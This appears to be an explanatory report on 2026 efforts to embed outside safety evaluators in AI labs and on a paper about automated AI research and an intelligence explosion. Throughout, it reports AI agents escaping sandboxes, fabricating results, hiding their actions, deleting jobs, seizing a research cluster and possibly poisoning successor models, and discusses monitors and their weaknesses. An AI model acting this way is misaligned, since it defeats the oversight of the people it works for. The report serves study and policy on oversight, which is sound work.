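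Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to begin with three areas. The first is the monitoring of internal agents, including whether it covers the important work, reliably catches harmful behaviour and leads to a proper response. OpenAI's monitoring in June would have failed the last of these requirements. The second is the permissions and security controls that limit agents, and whether agents can get around them. The third is alignment, which they want evaluators to test throughout a model's life.

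Small trials have gone well. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Later that year one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, and also found new weaknesses. The trials show that outsiders can find problems in three weeks that a company's own staff have missed. They don't prove that the monitoring was poor, because skilled attackers usually find something in a complicated system.

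METR's spring study of agents inside four companies is further evidence of what access can reveal. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

Evaluators in the office will overhear things that have nothing to do with safety, and the company may fear for its trade secrets. It may also fear what the evaluators will find, and its staff have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take home and making them wait before joining a competitor.

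They also point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. The comparison is useful, but those inspectors have a legal right of entry, so a bank can't turn away an examiner it dislikes. The weak point of the September promises is that they give outside investigators no such right.

### The agreements that followed

Anthropic acted first, announcing its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the next day that METR's researchers would use their employee-level access for safety reviews. METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic gave an early idea of the results.

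Not every inquiry moved quickly. Anthropic disclosed the first of its break-ins on 30 July. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a November paper that grades the evidence for the year's incidents, still lists METR's review of the break-ins as under way.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. They include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought their investigations valuable, particularly as no one had forced OpenAI to arrange them. But he argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised, and hoped they would lead to it.

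When OpenAI announced the agreements, it did not mention Altman's promise. It presented them as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord with six frontier developers, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. If he is right that the agreements satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's promise, the accord requires less than Altman had volunteered, and OpenAI has moved from the stronger commitment to the weaker one.

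A weak auditing pledge would fit the administration's general approach of letting the industry find ways to police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," a White House official told Curi, adding that companies that thought the situation was desperate were free to slow down their own models. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the opposite view in a Fortune opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that OpenAI's latest firings had exposed the risks of self-policing. The firings also matter to embedded evaluators, because much of what they hope to learn will come from staff, who may say less if they fear for their jobs.

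### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators had set out their own demands on 18 September in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that study or test AI. The letter has more than 100 signatories. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed it, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

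The investigators' independence depends on who pays them, who chooses them, and who decides what they may ask, see and publish. A lab can give up control of one of these and keep the rest.

Money is the easiest problem to fix. The letter's signatories want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the lab. They also rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs. METR takes no funding from frontier labs, though it did accept free model use from OpenAI. That exception seems tolerable because METR couldn't spend the benefit on anything else.

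The arrangements for choosing evaluators are much weaker, because the companies choose their own. This is dangerous even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that a company has a serious safety problem and that each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the others. If the company hires one of them at random, it has a 30% chance of getting a report that doesn't mention the problem. If it can collect five private opinions and publish the most favorable, the chance rises to 83%. If all five publish, the chance that none mentions the problem is about 0.2%.

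This is a good argument for the forum's demand that each lab admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI's four agreements are a step in that direction, but the benefit is smaller if each assessor studies a different subject, because then no assessor checks another's answer.

Freedman and Hadfield go further and support the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress that would create licensed verification organisations to judge whether a lab's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They point out that public companies don't get to decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. With licensing, someone other than the lab would decide who is qualified to judge its framework.

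The Hugging Face inquiry was weakest in scope, because OpenAI had excluded its own safeguards from it. A permanent evaluator could follow up an unexpected finding without negotiating a new set of questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. Amodei's promise would let the evaluators publish the refusals, which might be more effective, because a company will be more reluctant to withhold its monitoring records if the next report will mention the refusal.

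The promise to treat outside investigators like employees is generous but vague about access, since an engineer and a receptionist at the same lab can see different things. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for the same access as staff in specific roles, either those who carry out similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears closer to this standard than OpenAI's November agreements, if Mowshowitz has read those correctly.

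The most contentious issue has been what evaluators may publish. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. The labs feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The labs discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from simultaneously working at another.

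A minder may protect trade secrets but would also discourage staff from speaking freely. The ban on working at two labs would be worse if it applied to whole organisations, because few groups can do this work and comparing labs is one of the most useful things they do. METR had agreements with both companies by November, so if the companies adopted the ban, it must have applied to individuals.

The companies did not entirely deny the report. According to Radar Digital's summary of it, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Approval is much more worrying because it lets a company block an entire report, whereas a redaction leaves a visible gap and the evaluator can still publish a conclusion the company dislikes. Requiring approval would also affect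 the new evaluators the field needs if it is to depend less on METR.

Redaction is harder to judge. Another person with experience of the labs told Reuters that the information a lab considers most valuable often overlaps with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR ran into this problem in its November study. Charnock and colleagues would give the company a narrow right to remove sensitive details, leave the rest to the evaluator, and have the evaluator tell readers when a removal affects the conclusions. They want detailed reports at least every quarter. With a fixed schedule, the public would notice if a report failed to appear, an advantage they could have emphasized more.

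Publishing findings also does little if nobody has to respond. Charnock and colleagues want each lab to make one senior employee accountable for responding to the findings, and to send serious unresolved problems to its board or a similar body. Eventually, the worst would go to a government. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that even the EU, which OpenAI notified about the Hugging Face attack, doesn't require an independent outside investigation.

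On these five points, the September promises were strong on access and, on paper, on publication, but they did little about who chooses the evaluators. By the end of November the labs had kept much of what they promised on access but rather less on publication. Henry Papadatos, the executive director of SaferAI, had told Curi in September that the companies' efforts at transparency were good but rested on their goodwill, "and I don't think that's sufficient".

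### Whether the evaluators are too close to the labs

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too tied to the top AI companies. Others object to the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Its donors have funded much of the research on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Curi gives two examples, both involving METR. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials argue that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited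 to evaluating what the labs' models can do.

The reply about Christiano is a fair answer for the Hugging Face report, but it is less helpful for future work, now that METR has agreed to assess OpenAI again. The usual remedy would be for that investigator to stay out of the new assessment, or for METR to disclose the connection in anything the investigator helps write.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made a more systematic attack. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) found the same people and funders recurring across the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. For instance, METR's former chief operating officer sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to another member, Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, which compared the labs' safeguards in August, used to advise OpenAI and later worked for the charitable funder Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman also disagrees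 with many of these people about the risks themselves, and dismisses as "crank" the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity.

Bak-Coleman (2026) wrote a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, after people involved with the forum pointed him to its independence standard, AEF-1. He argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting work and pending job offers. He thinks the standard is lenient about family and friends, and he objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that it requires evaluators to disclose that a lab's competitor owns them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

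The forum could address most of these specific complaints by changing a few paragraphs. An evaluator can also go beyond the standard on its own. SecureBio, which tests whether models could contribute to biological threats and has assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, follows a set of principles that expand on AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator hoping to be invited back has a reason to go easy on a lab, whoever pays its salaries. METR admitted to feeling this sort of pressure over its Hugging Face report. A standard for evaluators can't remove the pressure, because the lab decides whom to invite. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would reduce it, and a legal right of entry would reduce it further.

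The two main accusations also predict different mistakes. An evaluator that is too close to the labs should be too kind to them, while one committed to the idea that AI may cause a catastrophe should be too alarming. An evaluator could make both mistakes by exaggerating what a model can do and then excusing the company that built it. METR's record in 2026 doesn't fit that pattern very well. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which an alarmist would have been reluctant to do, and in the same review it called the company's evidence far from adequate. METR could still be biased, but critics who think it is captured should be able to point to a conclusion it got wrong.

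The proposed replacements also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, is independent of effective altruism, but it sells its services widely and may want the labs' business too. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. They would be motivated to find faults, but also to learn each other's secrets, which the labs already fear from evaluators with no product to sell.

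Some outsiders investigate without being given access by the company. *Deviant Machines* lists three cases in which models in training probed public data providers, and the independent evidence for them comes from Transluce. But outsiders can find such evidence only when a model leaves traces outside the company. The same list includes an unmonitored agent that deleted computing jobs during internal use at Anthropic, and Anthropic is the only source for that case.

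## The paper on automated AI research, step by step

The day before their Washington briefing, Chan, Manning and 20 coauthors published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that AI systems may soon do most of the research that improves AI, and that AI progress could then become many times faster. This gave Chan and Manning a reason to worry about what happens inside a lab even when no agent escapes from it.

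Chan is the first of the 22 authors. The others include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and Anthropic. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, at the University of Cambridge, published the paper. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder are also authors, but Stan reports that everyone wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't represent either company's position. Those two presumably know what the labs' unreleased models can do. They also have an interest in making their employers' products sound powerful, although here they cite that power as a reason to supervise their employers more closely.

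Chan and his coauthors use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of progress into months or less. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed this could happen repeatedly. Chan and his coauthors concentrate on software, which includes algorithms, training data and code. A lab can use a better model in its research almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

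Their argument has four steps. AI already does a large and growing share of AI research. It may do all of that research within a few years. A lab could then run the equivalent of millions of researchers, because it can copy a model as often as its computers allow. That workforce would improve AI fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Olson reported them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but they claim only that this could happen.

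### How much of the research AI already does

The paper's most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, where AI completed 1% of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. Anthropic published the August figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, listed about 15,000 research and development tasks, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

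The 26% is the share of work that reached the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of it reached the highest level. But more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, so the low figure for March doesn't mean staff were working without AI until the spring.

One Claude model graded the work of others, and an outside grader would have been more convincing. The figure also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. A task that AI leads may take as long as before if a person has to check the result carefully.

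The other prominent figure, also from Anthropic, is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic adds that a typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

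Tests with a fixed goal are better evidence. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Testing whether AI can decide what to work on is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher did badly, 64%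 doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff, and the improvement over five months is more informative.

CSET describes a more sceptical view, that AI tools in human-led research are useful but ordinary, like spreadsheets replacing paper. That comparison suited AI in 2024, when a model suggested a few lines of code and a person pasted them in. It works less well for an agent that does a task from start to finish. Still, people choose nearly all the goals, and Chan and his coauthors note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

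### Whether full automation is a few years away

The paper says full automation within a few years is a possibility to take seriously, and it predicts "much more substantial automation" in that time even if automation is not complete. Its main evidence is METR's measure of the longest tasks that models can complete, with length defined as the time a human expert takes. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, AI will be able to do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

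Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to the doubling time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks in about March 2026. If task length then doubles every three months, it will reach roughly three working years by June 2028. If it doubles every four months, the rate Anthropic gives for the recent trend, it will reach about seven working months. If it doubles every seven months, the older rate, it will reach only about one working month. All three would be impressive, but the last would leave many research projects out of reach.

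The tasks in such tests also have clear measures of success, which much research lacks. The paper cites a study that found human reviewers would reject many of the code changes that pass a popular automated test. Anthropic admits that its models remain much weaker than people at choosing goals, and that more computing power and data may not give them this ability. It replies that breakthroughs are rare and that most AI progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. This seems right about most of the work. It is less clearly right about the most valuable part, and a company that measures its output in approved code would have trouble finding out whether it is.

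Field and colleagues found that experts were divided too, with academics more sceptical than employees of frontier labs. The lab employees have seen more of the evidence and also have more reason to believe it. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the date, because the same questions about what happens next will apply if full automation arrives in 2035.

### Millions of extra researchers

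The paper estimates the size of the AI workforce by dividing OpenAI's daily token capacity by the tokens needed for a day of research. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day for a person. This gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the number of tokens is ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

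This assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all the computing power OpenAI uses to run its models, much of which serves customers. If OpenAI gave only a tenth of it to research, the central estimate would still be 2 million.

The workforce would also grow without any new computers, because each efficiency improvement lets a lab run more copies on the same machines. The authors expect that even the current pace of improvement would expand the workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The authors cite a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between eight months and a little over two years, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of the decline.

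But a million copies are not equivalent to one researcher who works a million times faster, because some problems have to be solved in order and copies of one model may all try the same idea. The paper acknowledges both difficulties and adds that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. So the number of copies matters less than how much progress each added copy brings.

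### The returns to research effort

Extra researchers speed up progress, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder. In the paper, a number called r, the "returns to research effort", describes this balance. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

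The paper's supplement expresses this with an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much the pace of improvement rises when research labour grows, β describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. When AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

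The paper's values come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

β is so close to 1 that rounding it to 1 changes little. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. The table uses this approximation to show how much depends on r. Like the paper, it assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

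| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 10 months | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | 4.5 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.6 months | About 31 months |
| 1.4 | 0.76 times | 1.5 months | About 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times | 11 days | About 9 months |

### The tenfold speed-up

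The paper's best-known forecast, which corresponds to the fourth row of the table, is that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A lab would then need only about five weeks for what takes a year today. The calculation starts with software quality doubling every 4.5 months, or growing about sixfold a year. This rate comes from an estimate of how quickly better software has been reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Software quality has to double about 8.5 times for the pace to rise tenfold. Adding up nine doublings, each 76% as long as the one before, gives 17 months.

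The 17 months begin when AI has taken over all AI research, not in September 2026. The calculation assumes that progress at that moment is no faster than it is today, even though the workforce would have grown from thousands to millions. The forecast therefore probably underestimates how fast progress would be at the start.

Under the same equation, most of the speed-up would come late. Progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as today six months after full automation, about 2.7 times as fast after a year, and 10 times as fast five months later. Over the whole 17 months, a lab would make a little more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace, which is less than "ten times as fast" might suggest. A government that waited for unmistakable signs of an explosion would have only a few months left to respond.

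If the equation held forever, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, and the paper says that its model breaks down in this limit and that r must eventually fall below 1. But the tenfold speed-up comes only two months before the equation stops making sense. By the time of that speed-up, software would have to be more than 350 times as good as at the start, on the same hardware, and nobody knows whether it can improve that much.

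### How firm the estimate of r is

The central estimates of r are all above 1, but they are highly uncertain. The 90% credible intervals, given in a note, run from 0.73 to 2.09 for one area of research, from 0.38 to 2.71 for another and from 1.07 to 3.21 for the third. According to the statistical model, each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Only the third rules out progress slowing down after full automation. This uncertainty explains why Ho and Whitfill called their article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

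The data also come from years in which labs were rapidly buying more computing power. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power, or from ideas that work well only at large scale. According to the paper, this would make r look higher than it would be if computing power stopped growing, which is the situation the paper's forecast is about.

The estimate of λ may be a sign of this. A value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One would expect less than a doubling, since the paper warns that additional researchers duplicate one another's work. A lower λ would probably come with a lower β, leaving r about the same, so the problem is not fatal. If λ were 1 and r were still about 1.39, a tenfold speed-up would take around 23 months instead of 17.

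Another weak point is the step from better software to a bigger workforce. The step is sound when software improvements make models cheaper to run, since halving the cost lets a lab run twice as many copies. But existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training a model. A lab that trains more efficiently gets a more capable model, and the authors have to assume that this is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call the assumption "potentially questionable".

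Some errors could go the other way. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools for agents, which would make them too low. A more capable model may also be worth more than a proportional number of extra copies, if one excellent researcher can do what many average ones can't. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which could bias the result in either direction. Overall, the evidence makes an r above 1 more likely than not, but it is much too weak to support a forecast of 17 months with any confidence, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

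### Limits on computing power, tasks and time

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a lab can't copy its computers. Whether this limit would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. If an experiment of a fixed size can show whether an idea works, then software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments. But if each experiment has to be a hundredth of the scale of the lab's best model to be informative, the experiments grow with the best model as efficiency improves, and the lab can run no more of them than before.

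The limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in the second case. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic, because algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Both also coauthored the September paper, which treats the evidence on computing power as mixed. The newer position seems better, since past efficiency gains don't settle how large future experiments will have to be.

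Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided evidence for and against the paper's argument. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had supposed. This supports the paper's case, because a feedback loop in software would matter little if progress came mainly from bigger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and automation would not multiply it.

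Tasks that AI can't do would also limit progress. If such tasks take up a tenth of today's research time, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over or speed up almost everything. By the same arithmetic, if the 26% of work that Claude led in August took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

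Real organisations are more flexible than this. People whose routine work is automated can move to the remaining tasks, though fewer remain as automation advances. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. In this model, automation can offset diminishing returns. But the model includes progress in hardware, so it only indirectly supports an explosion in software alone. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both this study and the September paper, which cites the study as its main evidence on hard-to-automate tasks. The September paper acknowledges that it has no data on which tasks will resist automation.

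Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace would happen during a three-month run, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. A lab could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten runs, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

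Ord shows that if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, progress can't become infinitely fast within a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. The time per generation would have to shrink towards zero. This is a good objection to the word "explosion" in its most literal sense, but it is less effective against the paper, because progress can become ten times as fast without becoming infinite.

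### What the labs have measured so far

If automated research speeds up progress, the effect should already be visible at the labs that automate the most. METR's November study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence, despite its heavy redactions. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, and they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

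The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models, so either Anthropic was accelerating more than its rivals or some of the effect came from the choice of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the study as a sign that in less than a year AI might be able to build its own successors without people, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). He called this a naive extrapolation, and it is one, because it extends a short, uncertain trend into a period when the remaining work may be harder to automate.

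AI progress has also nearly doubled in speed before, for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This technique produced at least part of that acceleration, long before AI was leading much research. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so it did not simply count the earlier jump again. But another new technique could have contributed to the latest acceleration, and METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

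A related dispute is over how much faster staff must work to speed up the whole lab. After its staff reported producing four times as much, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought this far too high and guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If METR is right that progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, Redwood's guess looks much closer than Anthropic's. The lower threshold also makes an explosion easier to start.

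In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had been rising steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind credited the unusually good score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. This is the best available evidence that a lab can automate most of its coding without getting noticeably faster.

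A few weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, because people use the term in different ways. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and builds its successor on its own. In Faridi (2026), *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, it covers any technique by which AI contributes to a later version of itself, and by that standard every frontier lab has been doing it for some time. Kavukcuoglu was also partly describing faster releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report deserves more weight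 because it includes measurements, but the two labs may be at different stages.

Chan and his coauthors accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's finding, published five weeks after their paper, makes that more plausible for Anthropic but doesn't show that r is above 1. A lab could double its pace while AI takes over the easier work, then slow down again.

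### Why internal safeguards matter more as research becomes automated

A lab that uses AI to do AI research is deploying a model internally. According to the paper, labs use these systems in-house first, and a lot of automation could happen without anyone outside knowing. So the work that might produce an intelligence explosion is the same work that Chan says has lacked safeguards. His warning applies even without an explosion, because an agent with wide permissions can do damage at today's pace of progress. But the more research AI does, the more damage a missing safeguard could allow.

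According to 凤凰网's account of Anthropic's measurements, the company's live monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

Anthropic was running safeguards on internal work by then, but only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reached a person. If the agents did ten times as much and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the share reaching a person would fall to one in 20,000. Dawn Song, a coauthor of the paper and a vice president at Meta, told The Wall Street Journal that AI is now needed to monitor the work of AI agents, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that AI reviewers still make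 serious mistakes.

The kind of harm also changes. When an agent breaks into a company during a test, the victim may notice, and the lab can shut the agent down. But an agent that helps train the next model could pass on its faults. The paper warns that misaligned systems might "poison" their successors, and that people who no longer do the research may lose the skill to spot the problem. A lab that discovered such sabotage late might have to distrust every model it had built since.

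Faster progress would leave less time to repair safeguards that turn out not to work. OpenAI shut down the service its agents had taken over about six weeks after the first alert about them. In the paper's scenario, 17 months after full automation, six weeks would bring more new capabilities than a year does at today's pace. Eth and Davidson recommended in 2025 that labs put robust technical safeguards in place before they automate AI research. By August 2026, Claude was already leading a quarter of Anthropic's research.

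## What the paper asks of governments and which rules already cover internal use

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* asks governments to prepare in advance, because full automation could lead to a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, and a government that starts drafting laws on the first day would probably finish too late. Chan, Manning and their coauthors want governments to find out how far labs have automated their research, develop ways to steer and slow it, and get society ready for the results. They mostly present these measures as options that policymakers "should consider", and leave the thresholds, budgets and agencies to others.

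### Reporting and auditors

Labs would report standard figures on their automated research to governments and outside auditors. Some of these figures would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. To do this, economists need to know how a lab divides its research spending among staff, computers for experiments and computers for running AI researchers.

Other figures would show whether an intelligence explosion was beginning, such as the share of research that AI contributes and how quickly software is becoming more efficient. The main difficulty is agreeing on definitions. Anthropic's 26% comes from its own six-level scale, while Google DeepMind counts the code changes that still need a person, so nobody can compare the two. Chan and his coauthors admit that it is hard to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one.

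Labs would also report how they decide to give more staff access to an internal model, which important research decisions involve AI, how they oversee it, and what has gone wrong. These reports are the most relevant to Chan's warning. Some should be easy to write, since a company can disclose whether a monitor is running without doing any economic analysis.

Governments could also require some companies to host auditors from accredited private firms or a public body. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Labs couldn't withdraw this access, unlike the access they offered in the autumn. The main difficulty is finding enough qualified people who don't depend on the labs for work. Chan and Manning also want governments to help pay for outside measurement and to reserve the strictest duties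 for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold.

Another option is an outside evaluation before staff start using a model, but it is hard to decide which version to test. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025), cites Anthropic's disclosure that it gave staff several versions of Opus 4.6 while the model was still in training. Work would keep stopping if evaluators had to approve every version, but if they tested only the last, staff would already have used the others. A reasonable compromise would allow a small, monitored group to use a new version immediately and require the evaluation before wider use.

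### Conditions, isolation, shutdown and a speed limit

The second group of proposals would restrict what labs may do. A regulator could make continued development depend on adequate safety measures, such as robust monitoring of automated research. Adequacy would be hard to judge because there is no settled way to measure whether monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it. An inspector could check whether a monitor was running, how much work it covered and whether anyone answered its alerts, but passing those checks would be a lower standard than the authors want.

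Governments could also require labs to run certain tests and research agents in isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections. Isolation would make it harder for thieves to steal a model and for agents to reach other companies. But researchers constantly bring in outside software and data, and every transfer is a possible way out. Isolation also doesn't protect systems inside the network. OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of its research clusters, and an agent that did the same on an air-gapped network could still tamper with the next model.

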